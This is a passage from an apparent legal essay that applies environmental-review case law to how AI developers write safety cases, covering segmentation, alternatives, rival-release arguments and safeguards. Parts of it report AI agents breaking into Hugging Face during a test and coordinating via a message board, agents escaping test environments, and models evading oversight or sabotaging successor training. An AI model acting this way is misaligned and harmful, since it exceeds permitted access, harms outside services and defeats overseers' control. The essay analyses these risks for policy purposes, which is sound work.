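Kleinfeld warned in *Metcalf* that if judges search the file for signs of bias, agencies will move them into "the land of winks and nods". The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had a similar worry in *National Audubon Society v. Department of the Navy* (2005), a case about a planned landing field near a wildlife refuge, and declined to search the Navy's internal emails for evidence that it had already decided. The court thought such searches discourage frank discussion and give staff less reason to write down their ideas. It also argued that a study written to justify a decision will usually have visible gaps, and it found the Navy's study inadequate.

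The Tenth Circuit rejected that approach in *Forest Guardians* because an agency can produce a tidy study after committing itself, as NOAA arguably had. The court also said that staff can argue freely by email, because only a binding commitment from someone with authority counts as predetermination. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the court did not need to settle the question, since the challengers would have lost either way.

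The Tenth Circuit's reassurance would not apply well to AI companies, because it depends on the strict test for predetermination. A jury in a negligence case could give a junior engineer's angry email whatever weight it liked. California courts have also refused to create a privilege for a company's self-criticism, in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). Staff who know this may well keep their doubts to themselves.

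Google's conduct shows the worry is realistic. In an antitrust case over its app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that the company had a duty to preserve evidence but had let employees decide whether to save chat messages that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against the company.

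A developer that says its experts debated a risk thoroughly should be able to produce some record of the debate. If it can't, a judge can treat that as a reason to doubt the claim, much as the justices in *Overton Park* allowed officials to be questioned when they had left no findings. This gives developers a reason to keep records. A recorded objection with a considered reply should likewise help a developer, because it shows that somebody could have changed the outcome.

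Kleinfeld also predicted that agencies would choose authors whose views they already knew, and no rule about documents deals with that. A developer could do the same by giving its safety reviews to people who have never opposed a release. Their drafts would be honest and properly dated, so a judge would notice the problem only by looking at who got the assignment and who used to have it.

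## Whether the assessment covers the whole activity

A company can analyse a model honestly, before deciding anything, and still mislead because it analysed only part of what it was doing. Environmental lawyers use the term "segmentation" for splitting one activity into parts so that no part's assessment shows the risk of the whole. Agencies have a reason to do this under NEPA, because only significant effects require a full environmental impact statement (EIS). If an agency splits a large project into small enough pieces, each piece can pass with a short environmental assessment (EA), and nobody studies their combined effects. A frontier developer has a similar incentive when its safety framework requires stricter safeguards above a threshold, because two changes that each stay below the threshold might cross it together.

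But every assessment has to stop somewhere, and many splits are sensible. Courts have had to work out which ones are not.

### A road without its timber

In 1981 the US Forest Service approved a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area of Idaho's Nezperce National Forest. Its environmental assessment (EA) covered only the road. Over the next sixteen months it approved two of the timber sales the road would serve, each with its own EA and finding of no significant impact. Other agencies had warned that the road and the sales together could wash sediment into the Salmon River and destroy wolf habitat. The US Fish and Wildlife Service worried that the damage was being missed because the road and the sales were assessed separately.

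Ranchers, outfitters and conservation groups sued and won in the Ninth Circuit in *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985). The court told the Forest Service to study the road and the timber sales in a single environmental impact statement before deciding whether to build the road. It relied heavily on the agency's own documents. In its environmental assessment, the agency justified the road as a way to reach timber and rejected the option of not building because the timber would stay inaccessible. Its cost-benefit analysis counted the timber as the benefit.

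In earlier highway cases, courts had let agencies assess a stretch of road separately if it had "independent utility". The Ninth Circuit explained that a part qualifies only if the agency might reasonably consider building it alone. The Forest Service said the road would bring other benefits, but never claimed that those benefits would justify building it without the timber.

The agency promised to consider the combined effects later, when it assessed each sale. The court replied that this would be too late, because building the road "swings the balance decidedly in favor of timber sales". The agency also argued that the sales were too uncertain to study yet. The court answered that sales certain enough to justify the road were certain enough to analyse.

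### Four upgrades to one pipeline

Between 2010 and 2013 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded almost 200 miles of a line that carries gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It divided the work into four projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, reviewed each one separately. Environmental groups challenged the third, which added about 40 miles of pipe. They said this project alone had cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

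In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that FERC had unlawfully segmented its review of a pipeline. FERC had argued that each project served its own customers, who had signed contracts for the extra capacity. But gas did not enter or leave the line between the new sections, so no customer used the third section alone. The judges added that if contracts were enough, the company could have split the work into hundred-yard lengths. FERC's lawyers also argued that no end point was more logical than another, but the court said this would let FERC approve a pipeline one foot at a time.

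The projects were also linked financially. Tennessee Gas told FERC that the expensive early work had made the later expansion cheap. The first project laid about 130 miles of new pipe and increased capacity by 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas). The third project added 636,000 dekatherms a day with less than a third as much pipe. Anyone who judged the third project by its length would have badly underestimated its effect on the system.

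Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would rebuild the whole line. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this might be true but looked at what FERC could see when it reviewed the third project. By then the first was under construction or complete, and FERC's review of the third overlapped with its review of each of the other two for about six months. The court noted that the timing would have supported separate reviews if the first project had already been in service for a decade.

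### Splits that courts allowed

Los Angeles had planned an 18.6-mile subway when the federal government cut transit funding in 1984. The local transit agency then proposed to build only the first four miles. Opponents argued that the four miles were still the first leg of the longer line. In *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that they always had been, but it still accepted a separate assessment of the short line. The line would link the main railway station to busy bus routes and cut travel time across downtown by a quarter, so it was worth building even if nobody ever extended it.

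The court considered whether the segment had logical end points and substantial independent utility, whether it left alternatives open, and whether it committed federal money to the next stage. Alternatives were still open. After a methane explosion on the planned route beyond the four miles, Congress refused to fund tunnels through the danger zone. By 1986 planners were studying four other routes, all of which could use the original four miles.

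In *City of Boston Delegation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2018), the D.C. Circuit distinguished *Delaware Riverkeeper* on its facts. Algonquin Gas Transmission wanted to expand its New England pipeline system in three projects, and FERC wrote an EIS for only the first. The projects had largely different customers, prices and start dates. A combined study would also have got the later projects wrong, because Algonquin later cut the second project's planned capacity by nearly 40% and the length of pipe it would replace by 88%, then withdrew the third from FERC's review process.

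| Factor | Sign of one activity | Sign of separate activities |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or functional dependence | Gas had to pass through every new section of the Tennessee line | Each Algonquin project could reach the gas market without the others |
| Independent utility | Nobody claimed that the Idaho road was worth building without the timber | Four miles of subway would relieve downtown Los Angeles on their own |
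| Timing | FERC's reviews of the Tennessee projects overlapped | Algonquin applied for its second project seven months after FERC approved the first |
| Commitment to the next step | Only timber sales could recover most of the road's cost | Los Angeles could still choose any of four extensions, or none |

An intention to continue does not by itself make two steps one activity. Los Angeles plainly meant to keep digging, and its steps still counted as separate. The assessment of the road alone failed because the road made sense only if the next step followed, and because building it would have made that step hard to refuse.

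### Cumulative effects

Even if two projects deserve separate studies, each study may have to consider their combined effects, which lawyers call cumulative effects. If one factory already releases most of the pollution a river can absorb, a small second factory can kill the fish. The second factory's study would be misleading if it treated the river as clean, even though the two factories are separate projects.

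The D.C. Circuit required a cumulative analysis to identify five things: the area affected; the project's impacts there; other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions in that area; the impacts of those actions; and the total if all the impacts accumulated. FERC's environmental assessment in *Delaware Riverkeeper* failed because it offered little beyond an assertion that the other upgrades would not contribute much. Judge Janice Rogers Brown would have decided the case on that ground alone, without reaching segmentation.

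FERC did better with Algonquin. It discussed the second project throughout the cumulative analysis in the first project's EIS, but said little about the third because few details existed. When the second project came up for approval, its EA covered the third. The D.C. Circuit accepted this because a later study can add effects that nobody could estimate earlier. This approach works only if someone writes the later study while officials can still act on it.

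In 2025 the White House council withdrew regulations that defined cumulative effects and "connected actions", which agencies had to study together. WilmerHale reports that many agencies' replacement procedures do not separately require them to analyse cumulative effects, and it expects challengers to win fewer cumulative-effects claims as courts begin to apply those procedures. The segmentation rule also has support from before the 1978 regulations. In *Thomas*, the court relied partly on earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, and in *Kleppe* the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider pending proposals together if their effects will combine in one region.

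### What *Seven County* removed and what it left

In the Utah railway case, the Supreme Court held that NEPA did not require the Surface Transportation Board to study oil drilling and refining that were "separate in time or place" from the line, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh also relied on the fact that the Board had no authority over the drilling and refining projects, which SCOTUSblog notes other parties would start, if anyone did. Under this rule, the Board did not have to study the drilling even though it could foresee it.

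The ruling still lets agencies analyse such effects, as *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* points out, but challengers can no longer compel them to. Agencies must still consider the effects of the project itself, even distant or delayed ones, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream.

The court also conceded that interrelated projects, close in time and place, may form a single project within the agency's authority, as Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) points out. A companion piece, Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025), argues that oil leasing on federal land and the drilling that follows should still count together, because one or two agencies control every stage and, once they have leased the land, can stop the drilling only at great cost. This argument is close to the reasoning about the Idaho road.

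Lower courts have mostly approved whatever "manageable line" the agency drew. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes a 2025 decision in which the Fifth Circuit let FERC leave previously approved compressor replacements out of its review of a pipeline expansion. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the Forest Service leave a separate housing development out of its assessment of a mine.

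The D.C. Circuit took up segmentation again in *Save the Sound, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*. A small Connecticut airport wanted a longer runway and a new terminal. Its master plan also included taxiway upgrades, which the airport thought might significantly affect nearby water or wetlands, but the agency left them out of the environmental assessment. The court upheld this because the airport did not expect to seek final approval for the taxiways within five years, and the runway would be useful and meet safety standards without them. The judges still considered timing and independent utility, but they used those factors to check whether the agency's line was reasonable. They said they would have to accept a reasonable line even if they would have drawn a different one.

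The challengers in *Delaware Riverkeeper* would therefore have a harder case today. They might still win, because FERC had no good reason to divide the work where it did.

### Five ways to split an AI assessment

No court has applied these factors to a safety case. If one did, *Seven County* would help a developer less than it helps an agency. The Board had no power over oil wells, whereas a developer trains, tests, equips and releases its own model and can stop at any stage. Congress also has not given developers discretion over where their analysis should end.

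The authority argument is stronger when outsiders cause the harm. A developer might say that a criminal who uses its model to design a weapon is running a separate project. That argument would fail under California's SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a model's expert-level help with such weapons.

A split between a model and its tools should be the easiest for a judge to reject. Suppose a company tests a model that can only write text, then launches it with the ability to browse the web, run code and log in to accounts. The bare model has some use as a chatbot, but a company launching an agent is not considering the bare model as an alternative, so the bare model lacks independent utility in the *Thomas* sense. The model and tools also work together and reach users on the same day, so they are one activity.

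Customers may later add their own tools to a model. A developer could fairly refuse to assess every product others build, but what its model can do with a commonly available tool results from its decision to release the model. The chatbot safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched includes a safety margin for added software. A developer that omits this margin has shown only that its model is safe without the tools.

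Splitting one agent from the thousands that will work alongside it is more tempting, because a single agent does useful work and the independent-utility factor seems to permit it. But so would a hundred yards of pipe with a contract attached. If a company decides to run a group of agents on a common task, the group is the activity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its test environment on a given day. If 1,200 agents run independently, the chance that at least one escapes is

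1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11% a day. Agents that exchange messages are not independent, and one that finds a way out can tell the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had shared a message board, according to California's complaint. Testing one agent at a time cannot measure that kind of risk, however many times the company repeats the test. Agents that unrelated customers run for unrelated purposes are a different matter. Those look like separate activities with cumulative effects, as when many of them put a strain on the same outside service.

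Assessing training separately from deployment is like assessing the road separately from its timber. A company that spends heavily on a training run usually expects to recover the money by releasing the model, and having spent it makes deciding against release harder. Under the reasoning in *Thomas*, a release certain enough to justify the training run is certain enough to be included in the safety case for that run. The comparison is imperfect because the Forest Service could estimate the timber before it built the road, while a developer does not know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained it.

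A court should therefore accept a safety case written in stages, as long as an early stage includes a forecast of what release would involve and leaves the company free to decide against release. It should be much less willing to accept a single assessment that begins at release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an analysis confined to the public product would have missed the danger. Evidence about the public product may not apply to testing, since California alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes that product's safeguards during experiments.

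The case for assessing internal use and public release separately is stronger. A company's staff can get a lot of value from a model the company never sells, and the risks differ. The main risk of internal use may be that the model evades oversight while it has access to important systems, whereas the main risk of release may be misuse by strangers. SB 53 also requires developers to report on the two separately. Separate assessments seem reasonable if the company finishes each one before making the decision it supports.

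If a developer assesses internal use and public release separately, both assessments can miss the same risk. Suppose a thief steals a version of the model that staff use without the public safeguards. The internal assessment might cover only use by employees, and the public one only the version with safeguards. Both could be accurate without covering the thief's use of the model. A judge who had both documents could look for risks that neither covers.

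Successive small updates are the hardest of the five. Each update is useful by itself, and they may be months apart, so a court would probably treat most of them as separate activities, as it did Algonquin's projects. The answer would change if the developer had planned several updates as one upgrade and was already training the later ones when it assessed the first. Otherwise, the better complaint is about cumulative effects, particularly which model the developer uses for comparison.

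Suppose a developer writes a new safety case only when a model scores at least 10% higher than its predecessor on a test of a dangerous ability. Ten updates that each raise the score by 9% would multiply it by about 2.4 without triggering a new case. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed model would catch this cumulative increase. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy took this approach, calling for a new comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

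SB 53 also guards against splitting. It counts the computing used for later modifications, along with that used for the original training, toward the computing threshold. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. A court could hold the developer to that explanation. It should be wary of one based only on how much training an update involved, because a small addition can have a large effect, as the third section of the Tennessee pipeline did.

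### Whether every model leads to the next

Developers have a serious objection to this. Each model brings in money for the next one, produces data to train it and helps staff write its code. If a court treated everything linked in these ways as one activity, a safety case would have to cover everything the company might ever build, and nobody could finish it.

The D.C. Circuit faced the same problem with roads in *Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole* (1987), a case about widening a Maryland highway. It observed that every part of a road network helps traffic on the other parts, so if mutual benefit were enough, no road project could stand alone. In *Delaware Riverkeeper*, the court quoted this reasoning and distinguished the pipeline, which had one beginning, one end and no branches. A series of AI models is in most respects more like the road network, since each model has its own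 users and would be worth releasing even if the company never made another.

The objection therefore works against a general duty to assess all future models, but it doesn't justify ending an assessment at any particular point. FERC was also entitled to limit the scope of its assessment, but it lost because it could not explain the limit it chose. A judge could ask a developer why its assessment ends where it does, then check whether the same explanation would justify an assessment half the size.

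*Thomas* suggests a workable limit, which is that the assessment should cover whatever the company relied on to justify the step. If executives approved a model because customers would pay for it, its successor can be assessed later. If they approved it mainly because it would automate the research needed to build the successor, the assessment should cover the successor too, at least in outline. The evidence would be in budget requests and board papers, much as the Forest Service's own EA showed its purpose. A developer could respond by writing narrower justifications, but it would have trouble keeping them consistent with what it tells investors.

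Forecasts about a model that does not exist will often be poor, and Algonquin's shrinking plans show how a wider study can overstate effects. For most links between models, it should be enough to record the risk and require the next safety case to address it. This doesn't work when the next safety case would come too late. For example, if the current model will write the training code for its successor, and nobody will assess the successor until that code has run, the current model's safety case has to address the risk of sabotage.

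## Whether real alternatives were considered

A safety case that covers the whole activity but considers only the company's planned release gives executives nothing to choose between. Readers can't tell whether a month's delay or a tighter limit on users would have removed most of the risk at little cost. NEPA requires federal agencies to compare their plans with other options, and the national regulations in force until 2025 called this comparison "the heart" of an environmental impact statement (EIS). An agency can still choose the most damaging option, as long as it has considered the alternatives.

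### How the stated aim controls the options

Until 2023 the statute required an agency preparing an environmental impact statement to discuss "alternatives to the proposed action". It now requires "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". If one alternative is to take no action, the agency must also analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead.

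The "purpose and need" is the project's stated aim. Only options that would achieve the aim count as reasonable, so whoever writes the aim largely controls the comparison. Courts applied this rule long before Congress put it in the statute. In *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), Clarence Thomas, then a D.C. Circuit judge, gave the example of a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. A reactor in northern New York might do just as well if the aim is to supply New England with power, but it would be far less useful if the aim is also to create jobs in Vernon.

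The case concerned Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline that had looked at seventeen sites in four states and wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the expansion of Toledo's airport, studied only two options in depth: approving the plan and doing nothing. It had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and so helping the city's economy, which ruled out airports elsewhere. The majority accepted that goal, reasoning that Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had left their location to the market, and that an agency reviewing someone else's plan should take the applicant's needs into account.

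Thomas also wrote that an agency may not define its aim so narrowly that only one option could meet it, because the EIS would then become "a foreordained formality". The dissenting judge thought the FAA had done roughly that by taking Burlington's word that it had no other workable site. Kirsch and Rippy (1991) proposed an interpretation that would reconcile the decision with the NEPA regulations, which it appeared on its surface to reject.

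### Aims and options that courts rejected

Six years later the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, refused to let an applicant define the aim of its own project. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek and sell some of the water to a neighbouring rural district. The Army Corps of Engineers, whose permit the city needed, considered only options in which a single source supplied both. Cudahy (1997), in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, observed that the Corps had never tested whether a single source was necessary. For instance, Marion could have connected its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from Rend Lake, seven miles away.

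The appeals court ordered the permit cancelled, but it did not find that the reservoir was a bad idea. Cudahy thought the Corps was "maybe, even probably" right, but the public could not know until the Corps had checked. The record contained only assertions, without figures, that two projects would cost more than one. A trial judge had pointed out the same gap about five years earlier, when rejecting the Corps's first and shorter study. The Corps then produced a full EIS, held a hearing and received over a thousand written comments, but still never questioned the use of a single source.

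*Simmons* and *Busey* conflict on whose goal determines the alternatives an agency must consider. In *Simmons*, the Seventh Circuit looked to the project's general goal, which in Marion was to supply more water to two sets of customers. In *Busey*, the D.C. Circuit let the FAA adopt something close to the applicant's own goal. Judge Cudahy's opinion in *Simmons* cited *Busey* as contrary authority and quoted its dissent on the need for skepticism towards "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary of the project".

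The Ninth Circuit took the skeptical side in a dispute over an old mine near Joshua Tree National Park in California. The mine's owner, Kaiser, wanted to build a landfill there and needed to swap land with the federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM). The Bureau's statement of purpose combined one public aim, meeting long-term demand for landfill, with three of Kaiser's own. Judge Pregerson wrote in *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010) that Kaiser might well want to find a use for the by-products on its land, "but the BLM has no need to do so". The opinion also quotes the Bureau's own handbook, which told staff that the agency's purpose, not the applicant's, dictates the range of alternatives.

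An agency can also fail by offering options that barely differ. The Ninth Circuit's *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999) concerned a land trade between the Forest Service and the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The Forest Service gave up 4,362 acres around Huckleberry Mountain in Washington State, including old-growth forest, for 30,253 acres of mostly logged land. Its EIS compared making no trade with two versions of the trade. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service*, a digest of the decision, calls the two versions "virtually identical". The court held that the range of alternatives was inadequate, and it was troubled that the agency had not seriously considered buying the land it wanted.

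Courts do sometimes accept similar alternatives, though. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Analysis of Narrow Range of Alternatives in EIS* (2012) describes a case in which two nearly identical alternatives were enough for an experimental thinning project in an Oregon forest. The court had already found the project's research aim reasonable, and few other alternatives would have served it. A judge therefore learns little from counting the alternatives in a document before examining the aim.

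### A forecast inside the aim

The Ninth Circuit still examines the stated purpose after *Seven County*. According to JD Supra, in a 2025 case about cutting down burned trees, the court asked whether the statement of purpose was reasonable and whether the range of alternatives was reasonable in light of it.

The Forest Service failed to consider real alternatives in the Mendenhall Glacier decision of September 2025, because its six options differed mainly in whether to plan for 15, 20 or 30 years of the same 2% annual growth in visits. All six also reserved 87% of the visitor centre's capacity for commercial visitors. The agency's lawyers called the growth rate "a fact" estimated from data, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska called it a policy choice. Most of the extra visitors would come with commercial operators, who need permits from the Forest Service, so the growth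 would happen only if the agency allowed it.

The Forest Service argued that it had to manage the area for recreation. The judge replied that this need not mean admitting as many people as possible, and suggested that the agency could have considered limiting numbers to give visitors a better experience. An airport case that the agency relied on was different because Congress had declared that artificial limits on airport capacity were against the public interest.

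In May 2026 the judge let construction continue but held the agency to its commitment not to increase commercial permits until it had revised the purpose and the alternatives, according to the Juneau Empire's *Federal court allows Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center project to proceed after lawsuit* (2026).

### "Stay at the frontier"

A developer deciding what to do with a new model has several real options. If its safety case gives the company's aim as staying at the frontier, meaning that its best public model should be at least as capable as any rival's, that aim would exclude most of these options.

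| Option | What it could achieve | If the aim is to stay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Avoids the risks of public use, though not those of training or internal use | Excluded |
| Delay | Gives staff time to finish a test or fix a known fault | Excluded if a rival would launch first |
| Staged or restricted access | Lets a small group of vetted users find problems before everyone has the model | Allowed if the stages are short |
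| Reduced capability or autonomy | Removes a dangerous skill, or limits how long the model works alone | Excluded if customers compare models on that ability |
| Stronger safeguards | Blocks or detects more misuse | Allowed if they do not make the product slower or less useful |

These options are practical. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, holding back the largest until November while it looked for signs of misuse. A safety case written around the frontier aim might leave out staged release and instead compare the planned release with the same release plus an extra filter, much as the Forest Service compared two versions of one land trade.

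Case law offers a developer some support for setting such a demanding aim. When the government planned to replace the Woodrow Wilson Bridge near Washington, D.C., its own analysis showed that ten lanes could carry 295,000 vehicles a day, against a forecast peak of 300,000. The trial judge thought that falling 2% short was no reason to drop every ten-lane design from detailed study. The appeals court reversed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Alexandria Historic Restoration and Preservation Commission v. Federal Highway Administration*. By the same logic, a company might refuse to study a slightly weaker model because it would not match the best rival.

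A judge who followed *Busey* would probably accept a developer's aim of staying at the frontier, since keeping up with competitors is an ordinary business goal. A judge who followed *Simmons* would instead look for the general goal behind that aim, such as giving programmers a useful assistant or earning enough to pay for research. A model released three months later might serve either goal. *National Parks* does not fit well here, because the Bureau of Land Management's mistake was to adopt a private company's aims as its own. A developer is itself a private company, so there is no agency purpose to compare with its aims.

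The nearest substitute may be the mission a developer has adopted. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building such a system first. The court in Alaska reasoned that a duty to provide recreation did not require admitting everyone. A judge could similarly conclude that benefiting humanity does not automatically require having the most capable model. Developers reply that a company at the frontier can study the most dangerous systems and influence how governments treat them. That may be true, just as a single reservoir may have been best for Marion, but the developer would have to argue for it in the safety case.

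### Whether rivals will release it anyway

Developers have a more serious argument against holding back. They say that if another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, withholding their own makes the world no safer, so a safety case should count only the risk that their own release would add. In NEPA terms, they are predicting that the no-action alternative, in which they don't release the model, would be about as dangerous as releasing it.

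Agencies may make this claim, and NEPA now requires them to analyse the harm from not acting. But they have lost in court when they assumed the claim was true. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Bureau had leased federal land in Wyoming to expand two very large coal mines. It reasoned that the leases would not change national emissions because, without them, power plants would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. The Tenth Circuit held that this assumption was irrational and had no support in the record. Taking a large, cheap source off the market should raise the price of coal, and some buyers would then use less of it.

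*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) is even closer to the argument about rivals. Federal officials had approved an offshore oil project in Alaska after finding that emissions would be slightly higher without it, because the replacement oil would come partly from countries with weaker environmental standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the finding because the officials had neither estimated how the project would change oil consumption abroad nor properly explained why they could not. Both decisions predate *Seven County*, and a court might now give an agency more latitude over its modelling. Neither court denied that substitution happens, but both wanted evidence of how much.

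For an AI model, that evidence would have to show which rival would release a comparable system, when, and with what safeguards. Timing matters a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe in each month that it is available, and that a rival will certainly release an equally dangerous one six months later. Releasing now adds six months of exposure, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is

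1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. The added risk is close to zero only if the rival's release is close to simultaneous and the second model makes little difference once the first is out.

The developer would also have to consider its own effect on the rival. A launch can push competitors to hurry, show them that a method works and attract money to the field. If the rival's launch date depends partly on what the developer does, a safety case that treats that date as fixed could be repeating the Forest Service's mistake with its 2% growth rate.

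The argument is easiest to check when the comparable models already exist. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which let anyone download and alter them. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and compared it with open models from other companies. On most tests, at least one existing model came close to matching it, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A critic could dispute the tests, but anyone could examine the other companies' models, so the comparison did not depend on guessing a competitor's plans.

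Even good evidence leaves a problem that no single company can solve. Suppose five developers have similar models, and the first release would create nearly all the danger. Each can truthfully write that its own release adds almost nothing, provided the other four go ahead. All five safety cases then support release, and none accounts for the danger the companies create together. Cumulative-effects analysis under NEPA addressed this sort of problem. Because a developer cannot control the other four, its own release may do little extra harm, but that does not show that the system is safe, as a safety case must.

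### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some published frameworks already account for what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had actually changed, publicly admit that it was making the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A judge could easily turn these conditions into questions.

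Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk Anthropic caused would be small. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause unilaterally and committed instead to delay in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors.

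Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic also said that without government help, a single company probably could not achieve some of the protections its old policy would have required, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers.

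Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine that the change was understandable but worrying. Under the old policy, a threshold could work as a tripwire. Painter warned that without one, danger could build up gradually without any single event triggering an alarm. Another objection is that the new policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close behind, which is when a promise to pause matters most. If each company may continue because the others will, its decision to continue also gives the others a reason to do so.

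The change also affects what a court could enforce. California's SB 53 holds a large developer to its published framework, so the Attorney General can check whether a company kept a plain promise to pause. A promise that depends on whether the company believes it has a significant lead is much harder to enforce, because the judge would have to ask what executives believed about their competitors, and on what evidence. Still, Anthropic was open about the change, and its framework would have been less honest if it had included a pledge the company no longer intended to keep.

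### When a developer has to compare options at all

The main obstacle to using these court cases is that NEPA requires agencies to consider alternatives, and no equivalent rule applies to a safety case. Its author has to show that one system is safe enough for one use. If the argument succeeds, the author can reasonably say that it does not matter whether another plan would have been safer. SB 53 does not list a comparison of options among the subjects a framework must cover, so a court enforcing that statute could not fault a safety case simply for omitting one unless the developer's own framework promised it.

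A negligence claim can bring alternatives into court, since the plaintiff has to name a precaution that the company should have taken. California's product liability law goes further. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a jury can weigh the dangers of a product's design against the feasibility and cost of a safer one. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A developer that had never examined a safer version would find that difficult. Courts have not settled how far to treat an AI model as a product, and both kinds of claim are normally available only after someone has been hurt.

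A developer can also bring the comparison into court by voluntarily claiming that rivals would have released the same thing anyway. If it publishes that claim to explain why a dangerous model adds little risk, it has made a statement about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements of that kind. The state could then ask which rival the company had in mind, when it expected that rival's release, and who had checked.

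## Whether the safeguards are shown to work

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to argue in the safety case that safeguards will prevent that harm, for example by making the model refuse certain requests, monitoring what it does or limiting the systems it can reach. Agencies often make a similar argument in environmental studies, where they admit that a project would cause damage but predict that mitigation will reduce it. Judges have had to decide how much support that prediction needs.

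### Discussed but not adopted

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the ski resort case. The Forest Service estimated that development around the resort might shrink the mule deer herd by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half. The Forest Service's study suggested remedies such as zoning to keep buildings off the deer's winter range and limits on wood stoves to protect the valley's air. Most of these required action by the county or the state, and the study left the details for later.

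The Ninth Circuit had rejected the study because nobody had developed the measures or assessed whether they would work. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a study must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge the project's consequences fairly, but that the agency need not draw up or adopt a complete plan. The Forest Service also did not need an assurance that the county would carry out its share of the measures.

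Justice John Paul Stevens explained why the discussion matters even when nobody has to act on it. Readers cannot tell how serious a harm is until they know what could be done about it, because damage that a trivial expense could fully repair is less serious than damage that vast spending could only slightly reduce. Stevens based the duty to include the discussion partly on White House regulations that have since been withdrawn. He also based it on the statute, which makes agencies report the harm that "cannot be avoided", so the duty should outlast the regulations.

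An agency can choose not to adopt mitigation, but a company making a safety case does not have the same freedom, because it has to conclude that its system is safe enough. If that conclusion depends on a safeguard, the company must have the safeguard in place and working.

### Lists and analyses

Lower courts then had to decide how much detail was enough. In *Neighbors of Cuddy Mountain v. United States Forest Service* (Fletcher, 1998), the Forest Service wanted to sell 18.8 million board feet of timber in Idaho. It admitted that the logging would wash more sediment into three creeks where redband trout lived. To compensate, it proposed to improve fish habitat in other streams, for instance by fencing out cattle. It wrote in its environmental study that such work "can be effective but cannot be quantified with present data."

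The Ninth Circuit found this perfunctory. The agency had not said in its study whether anything would reduce the sediment in the three creeks. It had neither estimated how well the proposed measures would work nor explained why it couldn't. Fletcher also quoted the agency's own experts, who had written that the measures "are not mitigation" and were too general for anyone to tell where or how staff would use them. The timber sale was already complete when a later appeal reached the court in 2002, according to the opinion on Justia.

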